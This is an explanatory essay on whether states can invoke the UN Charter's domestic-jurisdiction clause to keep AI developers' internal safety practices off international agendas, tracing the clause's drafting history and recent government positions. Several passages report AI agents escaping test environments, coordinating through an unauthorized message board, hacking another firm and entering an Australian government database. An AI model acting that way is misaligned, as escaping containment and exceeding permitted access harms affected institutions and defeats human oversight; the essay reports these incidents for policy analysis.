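# Whether states can block international discussion of AI developers' internal safety practices on sovereignty grounds

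## What the objection is and what it is aimed at

The domestic-jurisdiction objection is a state's claim that an international body may not take up a matter because the matter belongs to that state alone. Lawyers use "domestic jurisdiction" to mean the matters a state is free to decide because international law does not bind it on them. Governments have raised the objection at the United Nations since the 1940s, over subjects including racial policy and colonial rule. A newer subject is the conduct of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

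Suppose a government asks the UN General Assembly to discuss how a company in another country keeps its unreleased AI models from escaping their test environment. The host state, where the company is based and whose law governs it, replies that the matter is its own affair. Does that objection keep the item off the agenda? If not, what can the host state still prevent?

Such a request could cite recent incidents. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some built by OpenAI, the Californian company behind ChatGPT, escaped their testing environment and breached the systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face. Its co-founder described the episode to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. On the same day, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent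 had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files.

### Internal safety practices

A developer's internal safety practices are what it does inside the company to test, contain, secure and monitor its models, including unreleased ones. Many of these practices are based on documents that companies write for themselves. Anthropic, for example, manages catastrophic risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework.

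The most familiar practice is testing before release, in which company staff or invited outsiders try to find out what harm a model could do. Part of this work is red-teaming, where testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes a job that Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, whose work would include designing ways to measure what the company's Claude models can do in those fields. The results of such tests are awkward to share because a full account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would give readers some help in making one.

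A developer also needs safeguards on models that it uses only inside the company. It can use a new model for its own coding and research well before release, and it may never release some models. The safeguards include test environments with no route to the internet, limits on the accounts and systems a model can reach, and monitoring of what it does. The Hugging Face breach was a failure of such safeguards. Outsiders have the least information about this area because there is no product on the market for them to examine.

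Protecting model weights is closer to ordinary security work. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies restrict access to the files, encrypt them, vet employees and try to keep out thieves, including foreign intelligence services. A host state can describe this practice as national security more easily than any of the others.

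Incident reporting means telling someone outside the company (a regulator, another firm, an affected government) that something has gone wrong. The reporting was loose in the Australian case, where OpenAI informed the government months afterwards, in a message to a general email address, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council meeting for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents.

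Some governments have already made demands about these practices. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and systems for sharing reports of serious incidents. The signatories listed in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) do not include the United States or China, the two states whose consent would matter most.

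### The host states and the international bodies

The main developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (DeepSeek). China has imposed rules on algorithms and training data, while President Donald Trump has argued that the United States needs no new laws specific to AI. In the autumn of 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which expresses the belief that each company should put in place four layers of controls and audits. It does not legally compel them to do so, as a former official points out in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. That weakness does not by itself defeat a domestic-jurisdiction objection, because a state that is free to decide a matter is also free to leave it largely to the companies.

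Six kinds of forum come into question, and they differ a good deal in what they can do.

The Security Council has fifteen members and the main responsibility for international peace and security. Its decisions can bind every UN member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, so both main host states always have a seat. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said that the danger of AI slipping out of control in ways that affect international security falls squarely within the Council's mandate.

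All 193 UN members have one vote each in the General Assembly. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty. It can make recommendations, but it cannot order a state to change its laws or a company to change its practices.

The Human Rights Council is a Geneva-based body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. It reviews the human rights record of every UN member in turn and can appoint experts or commissions to investigate particular countries and themes. A company's safety practices come before the Council only when someone presents them as a human rights question.

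The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's 40 experts serve in their personal capacity and produce one report a year, which draws together existing research without prescribing policy. The resolution gives the Panel no power to demand information from a company or a state, so it can see what a developer keeps private only if the developer, its government or a leaker provides it.

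The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is open to all member states, with companies, academics and civil society also taking part. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its subjects include safe and secure AI systems, transparency and human oversight, and are broad enough to cover company safety practices, though military AI is outside the remit of both the Dialogue and the Panel. The two co-chairs write a summary of each session. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement role.

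Outside the UN, some international groups agree texts by consensus. The best known is the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, and its texts are not binding. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States welcomed the G20's AI principles when they were adopted in 2019. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain intends to put AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027.

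### A ladder of international action

"Taking up" a matter can mean anything from holding a short debate to imposing sanctions. The table orders these actions by how much each requires of the host state, using the company's unreleased models as the example.

| Step | What the body does | Where the power comes from | Applied to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Puts the matter on an agenda and debates it | Charter, Articles 10, 11 and 35 | Delegates debate the danger of escapes, using published accounts |
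| Recommendation | Adopts a text that urges action | Charter, Articles 10, 14 and 36 | The Assembly urges host states to require secure test environments |
| Inquiry | Gathers evidence and reports findings | Charter, Article 34; mandates from the Human Rights Council | Investigators ask the company for its records of an escape |
| Inspection | Sends people or instruments to the site | A treaty that the host state has joined, or an order of the Security Council | Inspectors examine the test environment themselves |
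| Binding decision | Orders states to act | Charter, Articles 25 and 39 to 42 | The Security Council orders the host state to stop a project |

Discussion in this sense carries no power to demand information or compel anyone. It can stay general, or it can name a company and draw on what journalists and the company have published. Scrutiny means examining a particular developer's practices, which requires information about them, and the developer and the host state hold most of it. Investigators can request that information through an inquiry or collect it themselves through an inspection.

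The Charter distinguishes between discussing a dispute and making recommendations on it. While the Security Council is exercising its functions over a dispute, Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on that dispute unless the Council asks for them, but does not bar the Assembly from discussing it. The drafters evidently thought that a body could properly debate a question even while it was not entitled to make recommendations on it.

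The steps need not happen in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council imposed weapons inspections on Iraq by binding decision. More often, inspections depend on a treaty, and therefore on the consent of the state being inspected.

An objection that fails against discussion may therefore succeed against a more intrusive measure, such as inspection. The 1963 nuclear test-ban talks illustrate this, although the dispute there was about intrusion and spying, not domestic jurisdiction as such. The Soviet Union was willing to negotiate over its nuclear tests, but it offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven, and each side knew that inspectors might also be spies. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts. AI inspections raise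 a similar problem, because an inspector who studies how a company protects its model weights also learns where that protection is weak.

States made a similar distinction at the Security Council in September 2026. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory scheme and wanted bodies like the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador argued that states should decide on AI controls at the national level. Both men were speaking in an international discussion of AI safety. They objected to who makes the rules, and a state can consistently hold that view while attending or joining the debate.

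### The text of Article 2(7)

States that raise the objection at the UN usually rely on Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter. Under its first and most important clause, nothing in the Charter "shall authorize the United Nations to intervene" in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The clause limits the UN's own authority. Whether a debate can count as intervention has long been disputed, and the clause does not define "intervene".

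Under the middle clause, the Charter does not "require the Members to submit such matters to settlement", so a state need not bring a domestic matter to the UN's procedures for resolving disputes. The closing clause makes an exception by providing that the principle "shall not prejudice the application of enforcement measures" under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that deals with threats to the peace. If the Security Council finds such a threat and orders sanctions, the host state cannot use Article 2(7) to stop them.

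Article 2(7) of the UN Charter is addressed to the UN, which affects where the objection has legal force. In *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, a proposal to the UN's International Law Commission, Mingashang cites a commentary on the Charter that concludes from the drafting history that the text was meant to regulate the UN's conduct, not that of its members. Some governments have answered that states cannot be free to intervene where the UN may not. Either way, the G20 is not a UN organ, so a member that wants AI companies kept out of a G20 text has to rely on something other than the words of Article 2(7). Mingashang also points to a similar clause in the constitution of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. He regards the meaning of non-intervention as unsettled and wants the Commission to study it for that reason.

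### No treaty provides for inspection

As of December 2026, no treaty gives an international body a standing power to inspect AI developers. The Security Council could in principle order an inspection under Chapter VII, but the United States and China could each veto it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy opened for signature in September 2024 and is widely described as the first binding treaty on AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). If it enters into force, a conference of the parties would interpret the text and follow how states apply it, but would have no power to impose sanctions.

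China's project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 states signed in Shanghai in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, notes that its functions range from coordinating technical standards to sharing best practices but do not include inspection. He adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) thinks the review of the UN's AI bodies due in 2027 or 2028 could still lead to one, but that states could equally shut those bodies down.

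Existing inspectorates do not fill the gap. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, a treaty that lets it verify compliance, and an interest in how AI could aid a chemical attack. Yet, as Sofi points out, it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations or red-teaming results. The nearest to an exception is the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models placed on the EU market and demand documents from the companies that place them there. That power comes from the EU's own legislation and depends on companies wanting to sell there.

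Verification between the United States and China, the two main host states, is still at the research stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 24 November 2026) explores what such cooperation might look like and where its limits lie. So for now, a host state that wants to keep foreign inspectors out of an AI company can refuse to admit them without invoking Article 2(7).

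## Three views of what a host state may keep off the agenda

Since a host state can already turn inspectors away, governments argue mainly about milder steps: debates, recommendations and requests for information. One view, called the national view here, is that a company's safety practices are the business of the state that governs it, and that international bodies should neither write nor supervise rules about them. The common-concern view is that these practices matter to every country a failure could reach. The no-effect view is a prediction that a host state cannot stop other governments from discussing its companies but can ensure that the discussion has little effect.

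### The American case for national control

The fullest statements of the national view come from the United States, mostly from Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that his government rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). According to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he wanted to rely instead on free citizens, cooperating statesmen and sovereign nations. He also called existential risk, the idea that AI could destroy humanity, one of the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress.

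He gave a fuller reason in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said governance should attend to "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". He advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, maintain an atmosphere of fear.

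By September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests, the American position had changed little. According to MeriTalk, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States supported international dialogue on emerging technologies, but that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. Anews quotes him as warning that dialogue, in the Council or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

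His main argument is about accountability. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, and he urged other countries to do the same for their own people. American voters can replace members of Congress who regulate OpenAI badly, but they can't replace a majority in the General Assembly, where governments that hold no free elections also vote. An international body could therefore impose costs on an American industry without answering to the people who bear them.

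But foreigners harmed by an American model cannot vote for Congress either. The argument is also stronger for a country whose legislature has acted. Trump named four officials in October 2026 to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but Congress has given the force no statutory authority, as Stan reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

Supporters of national control can also argue that no treaty removes the matter from the host state's authority. This argument comes closest to the legal meaning of domestic jurisdiction, but the host state still has duties that don't depend on a treaty, such as the duty to prevent serious cross-border harm.

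A more practical argument is that, as with inspections, what a developer reveals about its safeguards can help attackers and competitors. Trump came close to saying this after his talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, when he explained why he did not want deeper cooperation with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to The Irish Times. The same reasoning would apply to any body in which China has a seat. But this is an argument against handing over information, so it gives no reason to stop delegates from debating a published account of an escape, which spies can already read.

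Only the warning about drift is an objection to discussion itself. The fear is that a debate produces a summary, the summary becomes the basis for a resolution, and the resolution creates an institution that then looks for more work. Recent events give this fear some support. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. About a year later, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification, and Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a framework convention, the type of treaty that the UN adopted on climate change in 1992. The climate convention set no binding limits on any country's emissions, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for industrialized countries. The United States never ratified the protocol, so it never had to comply. This precedent suggests that discussion can lead to binding rules, but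 also that a host state can stay outside them.

Kratsios's claim is narrower than his tone suggests, because he rejects governance but accepts dialogue. His speeches of September 2025 and February 2026 do not mention Article 2(7) or call debate unlawful, and the press reports of his 2026 speech to the Council contain no such claim. The transcript of the 2025 debate records no objection from the United States or anyone else when South Korea's president, who was chairing, declared the agenda adopted.

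American practice is looser still. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that talks with allies about responding together to certain security threats were continuing, although the administration opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks. In September the United States and China agreed on a hotline for alerting each other to high-risk incidents. The hotline makes sense only if an AI incident in one country can be another government's business. In practice, the administration defends its freedom to choose which governments it talks to and what they discuss.

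### How Russia and China invoke sovereignty

Russia hosts none of the leading developers, and much of its criticism concerns where AI is discussed. In the September 2025 debate, its representative doubted that a topic as general as AI fitted the Security Council's mandate. The representative also complained that Western states were overrepresented among the fifteen members and might use the Council to preserve their technological lead. Russia preferred to discuss AI in bodies it considered more inclusive, with a new UN mechanism on information security covering cyberattacks involving AI and existing disarmament bodies covering military uses.

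Russia did not extend this objection to the UN as a whole. Its representative welcomed the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and looked forward to discussions there that respected state sovereignty and in which AI developers complied with national laws. Russia's objection therefore concerns the Security Council's competence and membership, and a state could fully accept it and still discuss a developer's safety practices in Geneva.

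A year later, Russia's deputy ambassador attached conditions to his claim that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and held between governments, 尚 and 谭 report. In a body that decides by consensus, any participant can hold up a text, including the state whose company is under discussion. And if only governments may speak, the people who know most about a company's safeguards are excluded. France had invited the heads of three AI companies to address the same meeting he was speaking at.

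China's position is harder to classify. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in 2025 that its role in advancing global AI governance was indispensable and that the UN should be at the center of that governance. A day later, in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he called the resolution behind the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel "a significant step forward in global AI governance". In September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", as quoted in The Irish Times. This appears to be what Kratsios warned against at the same meeting.

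Yet Chinese policy also emphasizes sovereignty. Non-interference in other countries' internal affairs is one of five principles that China has professed since the 1950s. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Ma cited to the Council, calls for respect for the sovereignty and laws of countries that receive AI products. It also opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs.

In these texts, the threat to sovereignty comes from foreign suppliers and blocs of rich countries. In December 2024, Fu told the Council that a few countries should not determine how the world governs AI, and he objected to imposing rules on others, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). The Irish Times reports that in 2026 he criticized Pax Silica, an American-led effort to reduce Western reliance on Chinese suppliers of AI and chips.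 He said each country should be able to choose the AI technology that suits its needs and the market.

None of this shows whether China would accept a debate about how DeepSeek tests its models. China could support a general framework and still object when another state names a Chinese company, and its insistence on consensus would let it do so without making a legal argument. In his 2025 speech, Ma warned governments not to stretch the concept of national security too far. He was talking about trade barriers, but a foreign delegate could fairly cite the warning in response to such an objection.

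### Why other governments call it a common concern

Supporters of the common-concern view base their argument on where the harm occurs. In ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that France had called the September 2026 Security Council meeting because of incidents that summer in which certain models had gone out of control and entered technology companies' information systems. In August he had already called for an AI "discipline": evaluating models before deployment, monitoring them afterward, and sharing information between states about serious incidents. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) adds that France wanted to discuss a possible existential threat to humanity and pointed out that several heads of AI companies had themselves expressed concern.

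The Security Council deals with peace and security, so an accident at a company does not automatically belong on its agenda. France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that this reasoning would bring the technology within the Council's purview. A European diplomat made a more dramatic argument to The Straits Times, that algorithms interacting with one another could trigger a war.

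Of the two best-known incidents, the one in Australia supports France's position better. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so Washington could describe OpenAI's breach of its systems as a matter between two American companies. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into a government database of health statistics. Washington could hardly call that an American matter, because a failure inside an American company had led to an intrusion into another country's public administration.

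Norway and Finland launched the declaration *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on September 21, 2026. The text, on the Finnish president's website, opens with incidents of this kind, in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. The first 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They call for testing and incident reporting, and want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

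The declaration goes well beyond discussion, because evaluators with enough access to assess a model's risks would have to see things that a developer normally keeps private. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison partly supports the national view, because IAEA inspectors work under agreements that states have accepted.

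Singapore, one of the signatories, went further a few days later, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards". The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* describes a treaty that would set out principles and create institutions for cooperation, like the climate convention. Balakrishnan argued that AI risks "do not remain confined behind borders", so countries need shared rules, much as drivers need traffic lights that mean the same thing everywhere.

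He chose the UN because it is the only top-level institution with universal membership. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he wanted every country to have a meaningful role, not just those with the most advanced models, the most money or the strongest armed forces. This matters to a small state like Singapore, which may hear about an AI incident only after it has done damage if the United States and China settle incidents between themselves over a hotline.

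Britain and France did not sign the declaration, as Hindustan Times points out. But the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke about company practices more directly than most of the signatories. He told the Security Council that "Governments must have the visibility to understand and assess what AI companies are doing" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He added that the leading companies had already committed to provide this visibility, and that governments could not outsource the protection of their people to private firms.

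Miliband did not say which governments should see what. He may have meant that each government should oversee the companies on its own territory, and Kratsios could agree with that. Or he may have meant that the British government should see inside a laboratory in San Francisco, which would be scrutiny across a border. Something close to this already happens by invitation, since he described Britain's AI Security Institute as working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading labs. Such access depends on the goodwill of the company and its government, which is presumably why he also wanted a single set of global principles and standards.

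Smaller countries had made similar demands before the incidents of 2026. In the 2025 Security Council debate, Panama's foreign minister objected that private AI development was escaping public scrutiny and wanted the Council to promote independent audits. Sierra Leone's foreign minister worried about the power that a few countries and companies hold over the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the Scientific Panel, warned the same meeting against ceding national sovereignty to AI companies. Both camps therefore appeal to sovereignty, which Kratsios takes to mean freedom from international rules and Bengio takes to mean that a public authority, not a company, makes the decisions.

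The common-concern camp also replies directly to the American position. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* complains that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from disasters that begin abroad, such as a pandemic caused by a bioweapon made there with AI's help. This is a good point because it applies to host states too. An American government that wants to ask about safeguards at a Chinese laboratory will find it awkward to have argued that such questions are for the host state alone.

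States that agree the matter is international can still disagree about who should deal with it. Greece wanted the Security Council to examine the consequences of AI for peace and security but to leave technical rules to other bodies. Latvia suggested an informal group of experts to deepen the Council's work. FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* reports both positions and concludes that the Europeans did not share a single position.

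### The developers' appeals and their interests

The leading developers have themselves asked for international standards. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He proposed common ways to measure what models can do, report incidents and check safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for international agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and stronger verification. According to FrenchWeb, he also offered to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic comparable to a food inspector's, which would cover internal practices that diplomats in New York cannot observe themselves.

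Both companies stand to gain from such rules. A large developer can absorb the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor can. Kratsios had said in New Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". Altman seems to have anticipated this charge when he told the Council that standards must not consolidate the position of established companies. ABC Color reports that Amodei's proposal for common safety standards that month included exceptions from antitrust law. These exceptions could allow rivals to agree on matters they must normally decide separately, such as how fast to release new models. A company that wants to slow down also benefits if the rules slow everyone else.

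These interests are a reason to examine the design of any standard closely, but they do not make the warnings false. People with less to gain have given stronger warnings. Bengio told the Council that the race between companies was "not a law of nature" but a result of their own choices. He wanted independent evaluations, authorization for the most advanced systems and legal liability for developers.

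The companies cannot settle the question of sovereignty either, because the domestic-jurisdiction objection belongs to the state and a developer cannot waive it on the state's behalf. If Anthropic invited foreign evaluators and the American government lawfully forbade them to see a model, the invitation would not give them access. But the companies' appeals are politically awkward for the American government, because it is difficult to present international scrutiny as an attack on American companies when the heads of two of them have asked for it, in person or remotely.

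### Talk without effect

The record so far supports part of the no-effect view, that a host state cannot stop the discussion, though a government that loses the argument over the agenda can still get most of what it wants. According to CSIS, the United States declared its opposition on the eve of the Global Dialogue's launch in 2025. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the Dialogue's first session still attracted representatives from 170 countries. Before the Security Council meeting of September 2026, the French news agency AFP thought that France risked a flat refusal from Trump. The meeting went ahead, and the United States sent Kratsios to speak at it.

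The other part, that the talk leads nowhere, has no official advocate comparable to Kratsios or Barrot. Its elements come from activists, journalists and policy analysts with different aims. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organization AlgorithmWatch, puts it most plainly. He said in response to the Norwegian-Finnish declaration that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on undeterred, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

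Spielkamp thinks politicians have misunderstood the problem, because society is losing control of the firms that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He therefore wants authorities that already have power over those firms to act. The European Union and the American government could enforce existing European legislation and computer intrusion laws, and make developers liable. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end the irresponsible conduct. His argument only partly supports the no-effect view, because it gives real power to the EU as well as to the host state.

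FrenchWeb raises the related questions of who would appoint Amodei's outside evaluators, what information they would see, and what authority could impose their conclusions. An international debate cannot answer these questions without the host state, whose law governs the company and whose officials control access to its territory. The Norwegian-Finnish declaration also leaves them open. Hindustan Times notes that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds at which states would act, so governments would still have to negotiate those terms.

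The Security Council's output in 2025 supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. After the open debate that September, the year ended with a joint statement on AI from only four of the fifteen members: Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as a Slovenian initiative. The statement commits no other members, but the low number does not prove that a host state blocked something stronger. Slovenia was about to leave the Council and may have wanted only a parting declaration.

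Even Balakrishnan, who wants a treaty, accepts some of the skeptics' premises. He called the lack of trust between countries a fundamental obstacle, and he thought it too late to call for a halt to AI development because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. But he concluded that governments that disagree about regulation could begin with scientific cooperation, comparable tests and quick cross-border reporting of serious incidents.

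The skeptics may underrate how much information can reach a debate without the host state's help. The Scientific Panel cannot demand documents, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel published an account in September 2026 of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face. Victims also have their own records, and a foreign government such as Australia's can publish what it finds on its own systems. These sources help after a failure has done damage elsewhere, but they are much less useful for learning about a weakness that has not yet caused an accident.

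Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that governments did not need a structure that all 193 members accepted, because groups of countries acting together could shape AI governance first, as they had on climate change and human rights. She was speaking mainly about protecting children, though. A government can regulate a chatbot that children on its territory use, but it has no comparable power over an unreleased model on a server in California.

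Kratsios's own words give some reason to doubt the no-effect view. If international efforts were bound to remain "purely symbolic" without American support, the United States would have little reason to warn against drift. Its warning at ministerial level suggests that the administration expects talk to have some effect, if only by making certain demands seem normal.

### The points in dispute

The three views part on four questions.

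- Can discussion itself amount to interference? Kratsios accepts dialogue but treats it as the possible beginning of control. Supporters of the common-concern view see a debate as something a host state can answer or ignore. The hard cases lie between a general debate and an order, for example when delegates name a company or recommend changes to its practices.
- Is the safety of a company's unreleased models a domestic matter? One side looks at where the company is and which legislature governs it. The other looks at where the harm would fall. They also disagree about whether international law already imposes duties on the host state when no AI treaty binds it.
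- Who decides what a body may take up? France used its turn in the Security Council's chair to call a meeting on frontier AI. Russia doubts that the Council is the right place for AI but accepts the Global Dialogue, and both Russia and China want decisions by consensus. A host state's chances of keeping a subject out therefore depend heavily on the forum.
- How much is discussion worth if the host state withholds its cooperation? Spielkamp expects years of delay while companies carry on. Baerbock and Balakrishnan think that willing states can make progress before everyone agrees. The answer turns on how much outsiders can learn, and how much pressure they can apply, without the host state's consent.

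## Whether discussing a matter counts as intervening in it

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter denies the UN authority to "intervene" in domestic matters. A host state that relies on it to keep an AI company's practices off a UN agenda therefore has to show that those practices are a domestic matter and that debating them is intervention. This section assumes the first point. Governments and lawyers have argued about the second since 1945, and both sides can quote the Charter's drafters.

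### From the League Covenant to the Charter

The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had a similar clause on domestic jurisdiction in Article 15(8). It applied when a party to a dispute before the League's Council claimed that the dispute arose from a matter that "by international law is solely within the domestic jurisdiction of that party". If the Council agreed, it had to report this and make no recommendation for a settlement. The Covenant therefore had the Council decide the question under international law, and it ruled out only a recommendation. The Council could hardly decide without hearing about the dispute.

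In the Dumbarton Oaks proposals of 1944, the first draft of the Charter, the great powers kept the words "solely" and "by international law" but no longer specified who would decide whether a matter met that test. The limit covered only the peaceful settlement of disputes. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States replaced this text with wording close to the present Article 2(7).

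They moved the clause to the front of the Charter, among the principles that govern the whole organization. John Foster Dulles, later US secretary of state, explained the change for the United States. He said that the UN would deal with the economic and social causes of war as well as with crises. This broader role needed a limit, and he said the organization should deal with governments and not go behind them to impose its wishes on a country's economy or social life.

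The change from "solely" to "essentially" was meant to protect more matters from intervention. Dulles asked what in the world was still "solely domestic", and Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, agreed that the new word covered more. Employment policy, for example, is not solely domestic because it has effects abroad, but a government could still call it essentially domestic.

Dulles gave two reasons for dropping "by international law". First, international law was constantly changing, which made it a poor boundary. Second, if a treaty on a subject made that subject international, the Charter would undermine its own clause, because the Charter is a treaty and mentions employment, health and human rights.

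Delegates also rejected an amendment that would have let the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decide which matters were domestic. Dulles doubted that every country would accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. A UN commission reviewed the conference records in 1953 and concluded that the drafters had left each UN organ to decide case by case.

The UN Charter did not define "intervene", which replaced the League Covenant's ban on recommendations. Evatt told the conference that no country could permit outside interference in its vital domestic policies, but he also described the Assembly's right of discussion under Article 10 as "free and untrammelled". Dulles wrote afterwards that the Americans had wanted the UN to be a town meeting of the world, whose power would lie in public opinion. Both men could oppose interference and support open discussion, probably because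 they did not regard debate as interference, though neither says so explicitly in the passages that later governments quoted.

### Dictating or merely interfering

The best-known defender of the narrow reading was Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge international lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court. According to *The Authority of the United Nations to 'Intervene'* (Gilmour, 1965), Lauterpacht argued that the Charter used "intervene" in its established legal sense of dictatorial interference, which meant a peremptory demand backed by enforcement or the threat of it. On this reading, the General Assembly does not intervene when it discusses or studies a matter or makes recommendations, because these acts are not dictatorial and a state may decline to follow the recommendations. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, likewise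 thought that the clause barred orders but not advice, inquiries, reports or recommendations.

Lauterpacht made two reservations that matter for AI companies. He thought a recommendation might count as intervention if it put direct pressure on a state and enforcement was likely to follow. He also defended inquiries only if investigators did not enter a state's territory against its will. His view, the most permissive among the leading authorities, would therefore give little support to a UN team that demanded entry to a laboratory in California.

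Lauterpacht admitted that if the Assembly cannot intervene at all, as he argued, Article 2(7) hardly restrains it. He could suggest only that the clause might stop the UN from legislating on subjects such as tariffs and immigration.

South Africa's delegate, G. P. Jooste, pressed this weakness in October 1952, in a debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Adoption of the agenda*. He argued that the Assembly has no power to dictate, so if "intervene" meant "dictate", the Charter would be forbidding the Assembly to do something it could not do anyway. He concluded that the word must have its ordinary meaning, which includes interference, and that a debate can amount to interference. He also said that hostile debates abroad encouraged "malcontents" at home and made governments less willing to compromise.

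The 1953 commission replied that the Assembly can recommend coercion by others. The Assembly had urged members in 1946 to withdraw their ambassadors from Spain, and in 1950 it had claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when a veto kept the Security Council from acting. The ban on dictatorial interference would therefore still restrict some of what the Assembly can do. This answer is fair but weak, because it reduces a principle meant for the whole organization to a limit on rare calls for sanctions.

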